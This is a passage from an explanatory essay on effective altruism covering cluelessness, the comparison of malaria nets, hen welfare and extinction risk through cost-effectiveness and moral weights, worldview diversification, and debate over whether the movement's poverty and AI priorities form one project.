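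Greaves replies that the fully general rule is false but some restricted version must be true. We need one to say that a coin we know nothing about has an even chance of landing heads, or to learn anything from a medical trial. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), similarly argues that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that all practical reasoning would collapse without it. I find this convincing for the old lady, since the two dictator stories are symmetrical.

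Malaria nets are a harder case. Greaves calls the old lady's case *simple* cluelessness and contrasts it with *complex* cluelessness, where we have some reasons to think an act's long-run effects will be good, different reasons to think they will be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Nets prevent children from dying, which may change the size of the population. Mogensen reports that in many studies, parents respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children, enough to offset the lives saved, while other studies find a smaller response. If the population does grow, it may strain the environment, produce more inventions, or both. These considerations aren't symmetrical, so we can't use a principle of indifference to cancel them out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited (2019)*, a short reply to Greaves, rejects her distinction and argues that the problem is worse than she thinks.

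Mogensen argues that somebody who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to seriously ill children at about $7,500 each. One boy spent a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco, which cost the city about $105,000, though a pair of donors covered the bill. In 2018 GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, could save a young child's life for about $4,500.

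Mogensen argues that our evidence about the distant future is too poor to justify exact probabilities. He thinks a rational person should use a range of probability assignments and reject an option only if some alternative has higher expected value on *every* one of them. Decision theorists call this the maximality rule. On Bostrom's figures, raising the probability of extinction by one in ten thousand trillion would cancel out the benefit of saving one life. Nobody can rule out that nets raise it by that much compared with Make-A-Wish, or that they lower it. Nets therefore have higher expected value on some assignments in the range and Make-A-Wish does on others, so the rule permits both. Mogensen admits that he can't prove the range has to be so wide, and that he is relying largely on intuition.

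Effective altruists aren't the only people with this problem, because any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. Greaves points out that governments deciding whether to go to war, and people deciding whether to have children, face the same tangle of opposing reasons. Most of them make a decision and accept it. She suggests that the special unease people feel about charity may be a mistake, or may come from something other than the structure of the problem.

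DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, invited critics to attack his version of the argument. *Announcing*, the notice for the resulting essay contest, describes his view that our evidence about the future is too poor to yield *any* verdict on which actions better serve the impartial good. The contest drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the judges withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, had all already written in defence of the problem, so this is weak evidence that no good answer exists, though it does show that some of the people best placed to evaluate the answers remain unconvinced. Aldred calls cluelessness the movement's "central intellectual problem".

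### Ruling out what is worse on every view

If outcomes don't have a complete ranking, they may still have a partial one. Suppose three programmes cost the same. Malaria nets bring 10 units of benefit to humans, a campaign against cages brings 1,000 units to hens, and a weak health programme brings 2 units to humans. People disagree about how much a hen-unit is worth, but suppose every reasonable view puts it somewhere between 1/1000 and 1/20 of a human unit. Converting everything into human units gives:

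| Value of one hen-unit | Nets | Hen campaign | Weak programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/500 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 1/20 | 10 | 50 | 2 |

Nets do more good than the weak programme in every row. The hen campaign does more good than nets only if a hen-unit is worth more than 1/100 of a human unit. So there is no answer to which programme does "the most good" until somebody settles what a hen-unit is worth, but choosing the weak programme is a mistake whatever that value is.

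Funding the weak programme is a mistake only because the donor could fund nets instead. If the choice were between the weak programme and the hens, a donor could reasonably pick either, since the weak programme does more good whenever a hen-unit is worth less than 1/500. Mogensen notes that under the maximality rule, an option that is permissible in a choice between two can become impermissible when a third is added.

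"Do not choose what is worse on every reasonable view" can therefore replace "do the most good" for many purposes. It supports effective altruists' most common complaint about ordinary charity, that donors could achieve far more of the same kind of good for the same money. It also doesn't need the outside standard that Crary rejects, because someone with her own moral sensibility can hold each of the views.

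But a donor can't use the weaker rule to choose between nets and hens, and cause neutrality was supposed to make such choices possible. The rule's results also depend heavily on which views count as reasonable. If nobody reasonable valued a hen-unit at more than 1/200 of a human unit, the hen campaign would be worth at most 5, and nets would be the better choice on every reasonable view. Because a single extreme view can overturn a verdict on which all the others agree, Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the essay contest, proposes replacing the rule with degrees of preference.

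The rule can also be too lenient. Imagine a fourth programme that brings 4 units to humans and 400 to hens. It is never the best option, since either nets or hens beat it at every exchange rate. But the rule permits it because no *single* alternative beats it at all of them. Elliott Thornley, who won the contest, points out that allowing random choices can exclude such options. Tossing a coin between nets and hens gives an expected 5 human units and 500 hen units, which is better than the fourth programme on every view.

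A different problem arises when people make several choices in a row. Mogensen describes a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. One pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it's true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the claim's probability is vague enough, the rule lets a person turn down each bet separately and end up with nothing. A donor who considers one grant at a time could similarly pass up a certain gain.

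Cluelessness is the most serious threat because the table includes only foreseeable benefits. If it is reasonable to think that saving children's lives does more harm than good in the long run, the weak programme is better than nets on that view because it saves fewer children. Nets are then no longer better on every reasonable view, so the rule no longer excludes even the weak programme.

To avoid this, one needs a reason to set the long-run effects aside. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply one by proposing that we base decisions on the consequences we aren't clueless about and "bracket" the rest. This favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. The main objection is that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Kollin and colleagues reply that a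 natural extension of the theory to sequences of choices stops anyone from exploiting such circles. DiGiovanni, a co-author, still doubts that the best-motivated versions will give much guidance, because nets seem likely to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

If bracketing works, donors can still say nets are better than the weak programme, but only by leaving most of the future out of the comparison. Longtermists can't use this defence, because they are trying to improve the long-term future.

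## How are malaria nets, caged hens and extinction compared?

Donors have to decide where to give even though philosophers disagree about how much a hen's welfare is worth and how many future people to count. The organisations that advise donors usually start with a rough formula for choosing between problems, then estimate what particular programmes achieve per dollar.

### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

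The grant-maker Coefficient Giving devised the original framework, and 80,000 Hours turned it into a formula. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the value of working on a problem depends on three things:

- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Solvability, or tractability, is the fraction of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they devote to it.
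- Neglectedness is how few resources they devote to it now.

A post on the movement's forum, *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, gives these as ratios:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The middle terms cancel, leaving the figure a donor wants, which is the good done per extra dollar. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, health agencies spend $10 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would prevent 5 per cent of the deaths. Scale is then 1,000 lives for each per cent of the problem solved, and solvability is 0.05 per cent of the problem for each 1 per cent increase in spending. A 1 per cent increase costs $100,000 and saves 50 lives, or $2,000 per life. If agencies already spent $1 billion and doubling it still prevented 5 per cent of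 the deaths, saving a life would cost $200,000.

80,000 Hours scores the factors on a logarithmic scale because problems differ so much. It estimates that about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to fighting factory farming, which makes factory farming over a thousand times more neglected.

The formula has two weaknesses. Solvability is the hardest factor to estimate, and people often estimate it from what existing programmes achieve per dollar, which is what the formula was meant to calculate. Comparing the scale of different problems also requires a common unit. 80,000 Hours treats a 1 per cent cut in the risk of extinction as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. It calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says it doesn't fully explain its reasons for them. Weighing the two differently could change the ranking.

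### From the price of a net to the price of a life

GiveWell works in much more detail. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* explains a $96 million grant from December 2024 and uses Nigeria as its example:

| Step | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Grant, for illustration | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of reaching one child under five | $20.20 |
| Children reached | about 49,500 |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% |
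| Additional children protected | about 38,500 |
| Years of protection | 1.2 |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.68% |
| Cut in those deaths | 55% |
| Deaths of under-fives prevented | about 170 |
| Cost per death prevented | about $5,875 |

A malaria net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver. Reaching a child costs over four times as much because some nets go unused and many of the people who use the rest are older.

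GiveWell then has to compare these deaths with other benefits. According to GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, $10,000 might double what 15 very poor people can consume for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two young children from dying of malaria. GiveWell gives each outcome a *moral weight*. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit of value, correcting a case of clubfoot as 30, and preventing a young child's death from malaria as 116. The three options are then worth about 15, 240 and 232 units, so a small change in the weights could reverse the order of clubfoot and malaria.

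On these weights, the 170 deaths make the Nigerian nets about six times as good as giving the same money to poor households in cash, GiveWell's usual benchmark. But young children's deaths are only half of the benefits in the model. Preventing older people's deaths provides another 20 per cent, and the higher incomes that protected children earn as adults provide 30 per cent. Including them raises the figure to about 12 times cash. GiveWell then makes three adjustments:

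- It adds 53 per cent for other benefits and downsides of the programme.
- It takes off 4 per cent for factors specific to the charity.
- It takes off 15 per cent because its grant may displace money that other funders would have spent on nets.

The result is 12 × 1.53 × 0.96 × 0.85, or about 15 times the cost-effectiveness of giving cash. GiveWell puts the final cost per life saved at about $4,300.

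GiveWell's moral weights have changed a great deal. In early 2019, a child's life counted as 48 and an adult's as 85, based mostly on its staff's beliefs (GiveWell, 2025). GiveWell then paid for a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who valued saving lives more highly than the staff did, especially young children's lives. GiveWell raised both figures to 100, and later used a survey of about 70 large donors to adjust them for age. It says it remains unsatisfied with the result.

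One reason for doubt is that many people in the survey always chose to save more lives, however much cash was offered. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports the same difficulty in its 2025 pilots in Kenya and India, where many respondents said they refused on moral principle. Somebody who won't trade a life for any sum doesn't think a life is worth 100 doublings of income, so GiveWell is partly using the answers of people who rejected the question.

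### How much can a hen suffer?

Comparing people with hens also requires a way to convert hen welfare into human welfare. The research group Rethink Priorities estimates an animal's *welfare range*, the difference between the best and worst it can feel at any one time, as a fraction of the human range. The group assumes that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them.

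Nobody can measure how intense a hen's pain is, so the researchers started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. They listed about a hundred traits that might indicate more intense experience and searched the scientific literature for evidence of them in 11 farmed species. They combined the results in several models, then adjusted for how fast each animal may experience time and for the probability that it feels anything at all.

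Their median estimates are 0.332 for chickens, 0.515 for pigs and 0.031 for shrimp. For chickens, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.002 and 0.869, which differ by a factor of more than 400. These figures describe the intensity of feelings at one moment and ignore how long each animal lives, so 0.332 doesn't mean that three hens are worth one person.

Rethink Priorities gives an example with rounder numbers. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is 10 per cent of a human's, a caged hen is half as badly off as she could be, and a cage-free hen is a quarter as badly off as she could be. Leaving the cage then improves a hen's welfare by 25 per cent of her range, so a year out of the cage is worth 0.025 years of healthy human life. If her range is instead 0.332 of a human's, the median estimate, that year is worth 0.083 years, and keeping about 12 hens out of cages for a year does as much good as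 one year of healthy life for a person.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, estimated that campaigns to persuade companies to give up cages spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life was 25 per cent better for two years, the campaigns bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for one cent, while malaria nets bought a year of human life for about $100. A donor who valued the two years equally would think the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a hen's year were worth 0.332 of a person's, they would do about 3,300 times as much, and at 0.002 they would still do 20 times as much. On these figures, nets do more good per dollar only if a year of a hen's life is worth less than 1/10,000 of a year of a person's.

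The choice of method therefore matters more than the choice of a number within its range. Rethink Priorities assumes no difference between species unless the evidence justifies one, which raises its estimates for animals. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the researchers score each trait as present or absent, so that shrimp and bonobos can both count as "social". They also add the traits up, and the results would be very different if traits multiplied each other's effects. Bob Fischer, one of the project's main researchers, agrees that these are toy models and deserve low confidence, but he thinks the alternatives deserve low confidence too. He adds that some of the errors make the estimates for animals too low, since little-studied species get lower scores.

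*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* reports finding no contributor to the project who had publicly doubted that animals have high moral weight. The estimates may still be right, but a sceptical team might well have started from a different assumption about how similar hens and people are.

### Nets against extinction

Comparing nets with work on extinction doesn't require a view about hens, but it does require a decision about which people to count and a guess at a very small probability. Suppose that nets prevent a death for $5,000, and that a $1 billion programme cuts the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. The expected number of lives saved is the number of people counted divided by 100,000:

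| People counted | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, those alive now | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 20 billion | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 trillion | 10 million | $100 |
| 100 trillion | 1 billion | $1 |

Malaria nets save more lives than preventing extinction if only living people count, but far fewer if a trillion future people count as well. The two are equal at 20 billion. For people who don't exist yet, "saving" a life means making it possible for them to be born, so anyone who thinks adding new lives is neither good nor bad will use only the first row.

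The last row isn't an extreme assumption by longtermist standards. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) reach the same figure in *The case for strong longtermism*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity survives another billion years, with ten billion lives per century, is enough to give 100 trillion expected future lives.

The comparison depends as much on the probability as on the population. If the programme cut the risk by more than 1 in 40,000, it would beat nets even for somebody who counted only living people. It would lose even with a trillion people counted if it cut the risk by less than 1 in 5 million. No experiment can show which of these is closer to the truth. *Against longtermism*, a critical blog post, quotes a longtermist calculation that assumes $1 billion of well-chosen grants would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe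 by 0.001 per cent, the same 1 in 100,000.

Even a more modest calculation can depend almost entirely on guesses. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* estimates that preventing nuclear war could save lives at $1,250 each. It uses a 40 per cent chance of nuclear war this century, taken from a published range of 10 to 85 per cent, and assumes that such a war would kill five billion people and that $25 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk. If the chance of war is 10 per cent, the cost per life rises to $5,000, and if it is 85 per cent, the cost falls to about $590. The assumption about what $25 billion would achieve is even less certain, because it comes from work on pandemics.

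### False precision

Critics say that figures such as $4,300 for one programme and $12,500 for another are falsely precise, because they can suggest that both were measured. The problem affects the better-supported estimates too. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* reports that its main model for nets had 225 lines and that this complexity had led to at least two errors. *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings* compares three estimates, which found that animal work does 1,500, 60 and 35 times as much good as global health work, although all three used nearly the same assumptions and sources.

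The usual reply is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how much the answer moves. In the Nigerian example, varying only the malaria death rate across its plausible range gives results from 7 to 22 times cash. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, or about one for every $4,100. Its best guess is 16 times the benchmark, with a range of 5.4 to 20.8 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The low end of that range is below GiveWell's minimum of 6, so GiveWell knew the grant might fall short and could estimate by how much.

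GiveWell can also check its model against recorded child deaths. The footnotes to GiveWell's *Our Largest Grant To Date* describe a comparison of Congolese children born just before and just after earlier net campaigns. Mortality was 16 per cent lower among those born in the year after a campaign, while GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14 per cent. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* says the campaigns significantly reduced child deaths. That is a little too confident for the first-year result, because its 95 per cent confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect, though a joint test of all the children born after the campaigns gave stronger evidence.

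No survey could check the extinction estimate in this way. Sensitivity analysis can show that cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000 and cutting it by 1 in 5 million lead to opposite decisions, but it can't show which cut is more likely.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

A programme can also win on expected value when it is almost certain to achieve nothing. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* multiplies a cut in extinction risk of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar by 1.4 × 10⁵² future lives to get about 3 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar, though its author doubts that such work is so cost-effective. A programme a billion billion times less effective would still easily beat nets. A fraudster could exploit this reasoning by promising to save so many lives that the expected value was high even though he was probably lying. Philosophers use *fanaticism*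 to mean the willingness to act on such calculations however small the chance of success.

One could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but then a donor would, strangely, have to turn down a chance to save ten times as many lives because it was slightly less likely to succeed. Suppose she can save 1,000 lives for certain. She would surely prefer a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000, then probably a slightly smaller chance of saving 100,000, and so on. If each step multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, after 2,000 steps her chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 540 million. To avoid ending up there, she has to refuse one of the steps, wherever she sets the threshold.

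Funding the $1 billion programme isn't obviously fanatical, since people wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of a fatal crash is far below 1 in 100,000. But people can estimate from accident statistics roughly how much a seat belt helps, and the donor has no comparable data for extinction.

Many effective altruists therefore discount speculative estimates. 80,000 Hours starts by assuming that a programme isn't very effective and changes its mind only as far as the evidence justifies. In the simplest statistical model, the donor should move from her starting guess towards a new estimate by this fraction of the distance:

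variance of her starting guess ÷ (variance of her starting guess + variance of the estimate's error)

Suppose a donor expects a typical charity to be about as good as cash, with a standard deviation of 10. An estimate puts nets at 15 times cash, with a standard error of 5. She should move 100/125 of the way from her initial expectation to the estimate (10² divided by 10² + 5²), which gives about 12 times cash. Another estimate puts an extinction programme at 1,000 times cash, with a standard error of 1,000. She should move only about a ten-thousandth of the way to that estimate, which gives about 1.1 times cash and ranks the programme below nets.

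This reply depends on what the donor believed at the start. If she thinks that charities differ by factors of ten, and trusts her starting guess and the estimate equally, she should settle halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. That puts the extinction programme at about 32 times cash, ahead of nets. Discounting is sensible, but she has to choose how to do it, and in this example her choice determines which programme ranks first.

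### Benefits that come in lumps

Dividing total benefits by total cost works well for nets, since one more net does about as much good as the last. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that this method fails for campaigns to change a custom or a law. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. The first families to stop made it harder for their daughters to find husbands, while the family that made the minority large enough brought about the whole benefit.

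An evaluator judging a campaign against footbinding by its past results would have called it worthless just before it succeeded and superb a year later. A donor could not have learned from either evaluation what another $10 would do.

Effective altruists can answer that expected value still works when benefits come all at once. Suppose a campaign will spare 10,000 girls from footbinding once it has spent enough, and the amount needed is equally likely to be anything up to $1 million. Each $100 then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, so on average it spares one girl. Côté and Steuwer would object that nobody knows the range. Only one country ever practised footbinding, so earlier cases couldn't have shown campaigners where the tipping point was. Economists sometimes divide the credit for joint work using the *Shapley value*, which averages what each person adds over every order in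 which they might have joined. If it takes two farmers to lift a rock, each gets half the credit, but calculating this requires knowing that it takes two.

GiveWell prefers strong evidence of large benefits to weak evidence of larger ones. Côté and Steuwer accept that this preference is reasonable, but deny that donors who don't share it are making a mistake. They add that a donor who always follows it will only ever fund health and income, and never liberty or justice. They are right that if a method can't detect a certain kind of success, its failure to find any isn't evidence that such success is rare. But a donor still needs some reason to think that a particular campaign is close to its tipping point.

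### Splitting the budget

Coefficient Giving practises worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several sets of debatable beliefs about what matters and how to achieve it. It doesn't try to settle all these comparisons in one calculation. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an outlook that includes animals.

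Karnofsky began his defence of the policy by setting out the argument against it. Investors diversify because they fear ruin, but a foundation that fails to do any good isn't ruined in the same way. If one outlook seems 10,000 times better than the others, even a 1 per cent chance that it is right makes it the best bet.

Karnofsky's first answer is that returns diminish. Suppose one of ten outlooks is five times as good as each of the others, and giving any of them ten times the money does only twice the good. Putting everything into the best achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14. If the best were more than nine times as good as the others, concentrating the money would do more good. Karnofsky accepts that this argument works only when the options have broadly similar expected value. On his own figures, hens and nets meet that condition only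 if a hen's life is worth close to 1/10,000 of a person's.

His second answer treats the outlooks as people with different values who must make an agreement before knowing which of them will be rich. They might all promise that whoever gets the money will fund the others' causes too. Since ten times the money does only twice the good, the rich one would give up half the good she could have done by her own standards, and the others would gain far more. This is a principled reason to split a budget without a common scale. But Coefficient Giving decides who takes part in the imaginary agreement. Somebody who values rainforests for their own sake, or who thinks charity should begin at home, could ask for a share on the same grounds.

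Coefficient Giving now relies mainly on the idea that the outlooks have no obvious shared scale, and it accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". In doing so, it admits that it can't use "the most good" to choose between hens and nets, though it can still use it to guide choices within each budget. Separate budgets can also work against each other. If the health budget were used to help poor families set up egg farms with cages, and the animal budget then paid to remove the cages, a single plan might have been better by both outlooks.

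Splitting the budget is still more honest than choosing one exchange rate and hiding how much depends on it. But Coefficient Giving has no precise formula for the shares. It bases them on how credible it finds each outlook, so the amount spent on hens depends on the judgement of its staff and the donors they advise.

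## Do its causes belong to one movement?

Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, divides its money among outlooks that don't measure good on a common scale. Effective altruism might therefore be one project with several answers about how to do the most good, or several projects that share a name, a history and a donor. Some critics argue that one of these projects recruits people for another.

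### A public movement and a core movement

When MacAskill published a book on longtermism in 2022, many journalists described the movement's interest in AI as a change of direction. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that the leaders had held these priorities from the beginning. In her account, a public version of effective altruism has always focused on poverty and charity, while a core version focused most on AI, extinction and the far future.

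Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in Antwerp, spent four years reading what members wrote online. She didn't interview them because she expected them to be less candid in interviews than in forum posts. She collected over 12,000 documents and based her paper on 4,836 of them. About a quarter came from three forums, and the rest included the websites, strategic plans and tax forms of more than 233 organisations. She also used web archives to recover pages that organisations had deleted.

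Her evidence about the founders is strong. Toby Ord was working at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he thought of Giving What We Can in 2007, and Bostrom helped design the group's first logo. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the group's first American chapter in 2010, was writing a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future while presenting himself in the media as a donor to the distant poor. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to start with poverty or animals and often came to accept the arguments about existential risk later.

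According to Gleiberman, the public and core versions of effective altruism can share the same language because phrases such as "doing good" are vague. In public, impartiality means that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child in Manchester, while in the core it mainly means that people born a million years from now matter as much as people alive today. Charity in the public version means giving up cinema tickets to pay for nets, but in the core version it means donating to the core's own members, for instance to pay for their studies or a personal assistant.

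She also describes a 2018 recruitment plan in which the Centre for Effective Altruism pictured its audience as a funnel, with casual followers at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom. The Centre wanted to move as many people as possible down the funnel. According to the 2017 community survey, newcomers usually favoured poverty relief, and AI became more appealing as a cause with time and exposure.

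Gleiberman calls the later stages of this process indoctrination, but her evidence doesn't show whether people were indoctrinated, were persuaded in the ordinary way, or left. Suppose 70 of 100 newcomers favour poverty relief and 30 favour AI. If half of the first group leave and everyone else stays, AI's share rises from 30 to 46 per cent without anybody changing their mind. Gleiberman reports that many people who resisted the emphasis on AI seem to have left after 2018. Others did change their minds, including one forum user she quotes who took several years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped or bait-and-switched".

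The leaders didn't keep their interest in AI secret either. Gleiberman describes it as hidden in plain sight, and all her sources were public. Peter Singer's popular 2015 book ended with a chapter on extinction and AI, though he presented these ideas as the fringes of a philosophical discussion. But most people who heard about the movement from a newspaper column or a TED talk would not have known what its founders thought most important. Gleiberman's most damaging quotation comes from Jonas Vollmer, who helped to run the fundraising organisation Raising for Effective Giving. He explained in 2018 that the organisation prioritised the long-term future, but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

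### An aim better left unstated?

A movement that wants to do the most good could have a reason to talk this way. If a recruiter thinks that AI work does a thousand times as much good as nets, and talking about nets brings more people into AI work, then talking about nets has the higher expected value.

Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, asks more generally whether trying to do the most good might be self-defeating. People who constantly try to be happy often fail, and do better by concentrating on friends and work. If trying to do the most good fails in a similar way, then the way to do the most good would be to persuade people to aim at something else. Philosophers call a moral theory "esoteric" if it implies that people should not adopt it in practice. Utilitarians can accept this, since a theory could be true even if nobody ought to believe it. But effective altruism is supposed to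 be a practical project, and a project that nobody should pursue is, as Sebo puts it, effectively dead.

He distinguishes three ways in which this could happen:

- **Very indirect reasoning.** The ultimate aim would have almost no role in daily work. Sebo compares this to a group of amateur astronomers who call themselves the string theory club.
- **Deceiving others.** A few people could pursue the aim responsibly, but most would do harm with it, so the few would have to keep it secret.
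- **Self-deception.** Nobody could pursue the aim responsibly, so even its supporters would have to talk themselves out of it.

Sebo thinks effective altruism has a mild version of each, and that this is acceptable. Members may keep dangerous biological information to themselves, or wait to discuss longtermism until they can also explain why it doesn't justify harming people now. He also doubts the strongest version of the objection, because it implies that we can weigh costs and benefits well enough to know that weighing them always backfires, but not well enough to use the method for anything else.

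By Sebo's standard, beginning a talk with malaria because it is easier to explain is ordinary discretion, but letting people join an organisation under a false impression of its priorities is closer to deception. It matters whether donors' money goes where they were told it would. Someone who gave to a malaria charity because of Vollmer's organisation helped to prevent malaria, even if the fundraisers cared more about something else. A student who chose a career on the advice of people whose priorities she had misunderstood would have more reason to complain.

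### Where the money goes

If the work on poverty were mainly a recruiting tool, the movement would probably not spend much on it. In 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, put 42 per cent of its grants into global health and 15 per cent into AI. The ratio is slightly lower in the dollar figures. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reports about $90 million for GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy lists about $40 million for AI, of which $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI, and about $20 million for farmed animals.

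The gap has since closed. The table compares the money GiveWell directed, as reported in its *Metrics Report 2025*, with the AI grants reported in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. GiveWell's years end in January.

| Year | GiveWell, all programmes | Coefficient Giving, AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $397 million | $168 million | 2.4 |
| 2025 | $427 million | $351 million | 1.2 |
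| 2026, expected | about $1 billion | over $1 billion | about 1 |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that global health had received "much more money than AI" for many years, as eNCA reported. That was true up to 2024, but for 2025 it depends on what one counts. GiveWell's total includes $128 million from Coefficient Giving and $299 million from other sources. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's own spending on global health at about $150 million. Adding that to the $299 million gives $449 million, or 1.3 times the AI figure.

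But GiveWell raised much more than it spent that year. Individual donors gave it $516 million, and adding Coefficient Giving's $150 million makes $666 million, 1.9 times the AI figure. By the time Robinson spoke, his statement was more accurate about earlier years. New commitments to AI in 2026 were about to match or overtake those to global health. These totals also leave out other funders of AI safety, such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

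Spending on this scale is hard to reconcile with the idea that global health is mainly there to give the movement credibility. Klemin announced in Coefficient Giving's newsletter another $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, up from $100 million a year. But the figures fit Gleiberman's division into two groups. Most of the money for health comes from GiveWell's 35,000 donors, many of whom may never have called themselves effective altruists, while the money for AI comes largely from a few very rich people and the professionals who advise them.

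### Jobs and the most committed members

Careers have moved towards AI more than donations have. 80,000 Hours began by encouraging people to earn money and give it away, known as "earning to give". Gleiberman finds that AI or existential risk has topped the organisation's list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016. By 2022, 80,000 Hours had stopped promoting earning to give, and its top recommendations centred on AI, biological risks, forecasting and building the movement. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

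A dollar spent on AI safety also creates more jobs for members than a dollar spent on malaria. Grants for bed nets pay for the nets and for local workers to distribute them, while grants for AI safety mostly pay researchers and train new ones. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme's first cohort had five fellows. It now trains about 100 at a time, in several cohorts a year, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. So AI could dominate the working lives of committed members even in a year when more money went to health.

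Robinson told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that it would be false to equate effective altruism with it. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the October 2026 conference in New York, at first found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thinks he was wrong.

The 2024 community survey showed that ordinary members remain divided about the long-term future. This is evidence against treating the whole membership as a single camp, but it is weaker evidence against Gleiberman's claim, which is about leaders and the most committed members. Because she gave priority to their posts when choosing what to read, her study is a good guide to what leaders planned but a poor guide to how many members agreed with them.

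### One question, several answers

Defenders reply that a single question can have different answers. Suppose three members want to do the most good with $1,000. Amina doubts that anyone can predictably change the distant future, so she buys malaria nets. Ben thinks a hen's pain is about a third as intense as a person's, and gives to a campaign against cages. Clara counts a trillion future people and thinks that research can slightly reduce the risk of extinction, so she funds AI safety. If Clara shared Amina's doubts, she would have a reason to buy nets too. On this view, the causes belong together because the same kind of argument could persuade a person to switch from one to another.

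Some people do change their priorities because of evidence, as cause neutrality requires. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, is an example, whether or not he is right about AI. He joined the organisation to research global health. In his 2025 letter, he writes that he was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He half-expected AI progress to slow down each year, and changed his mind as it repeatedly didn't.

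The question "how can we do the most good?" is so broad that it could lead to almost any cause. With other assumptions, it could lead to campaigning for peace or reforming prisons. A group of Kenyan nurses asking the same question in 2007 would probably not have put machine intelligence on their first list. Ord met Bostrom soon after they both arrived in Oxford in 2003, and says they have been discussing existential risk ever since. Early supporters of GiveWell and Giving What We Can also spent time on LessWrong and similar forums, where people already worried about AI. The movement might have had different causes if Ord had met somebody else.

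Shared donors help to keep the causes together. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving tries to make an extra dollar do about as much good wherever it is spent within a cause, and sometimes across causes, but still faces some zero-sum choices between causes. People who work on hens and people who work on AI therefore have a practical reason to care about each other's arguments. The shared aim explains how members argue, but the movement's history and donors are needed to explain why they argue about these causes in particular.

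AI safety may be starting to separate from effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026), a former diplomat who has been involved in effective altruism since 2017 observes that AI safety now has its own training programmes, and that many people join it because they worry about AI rather than because of effective altruism. She thinks it is becoming a separate movement in practice.

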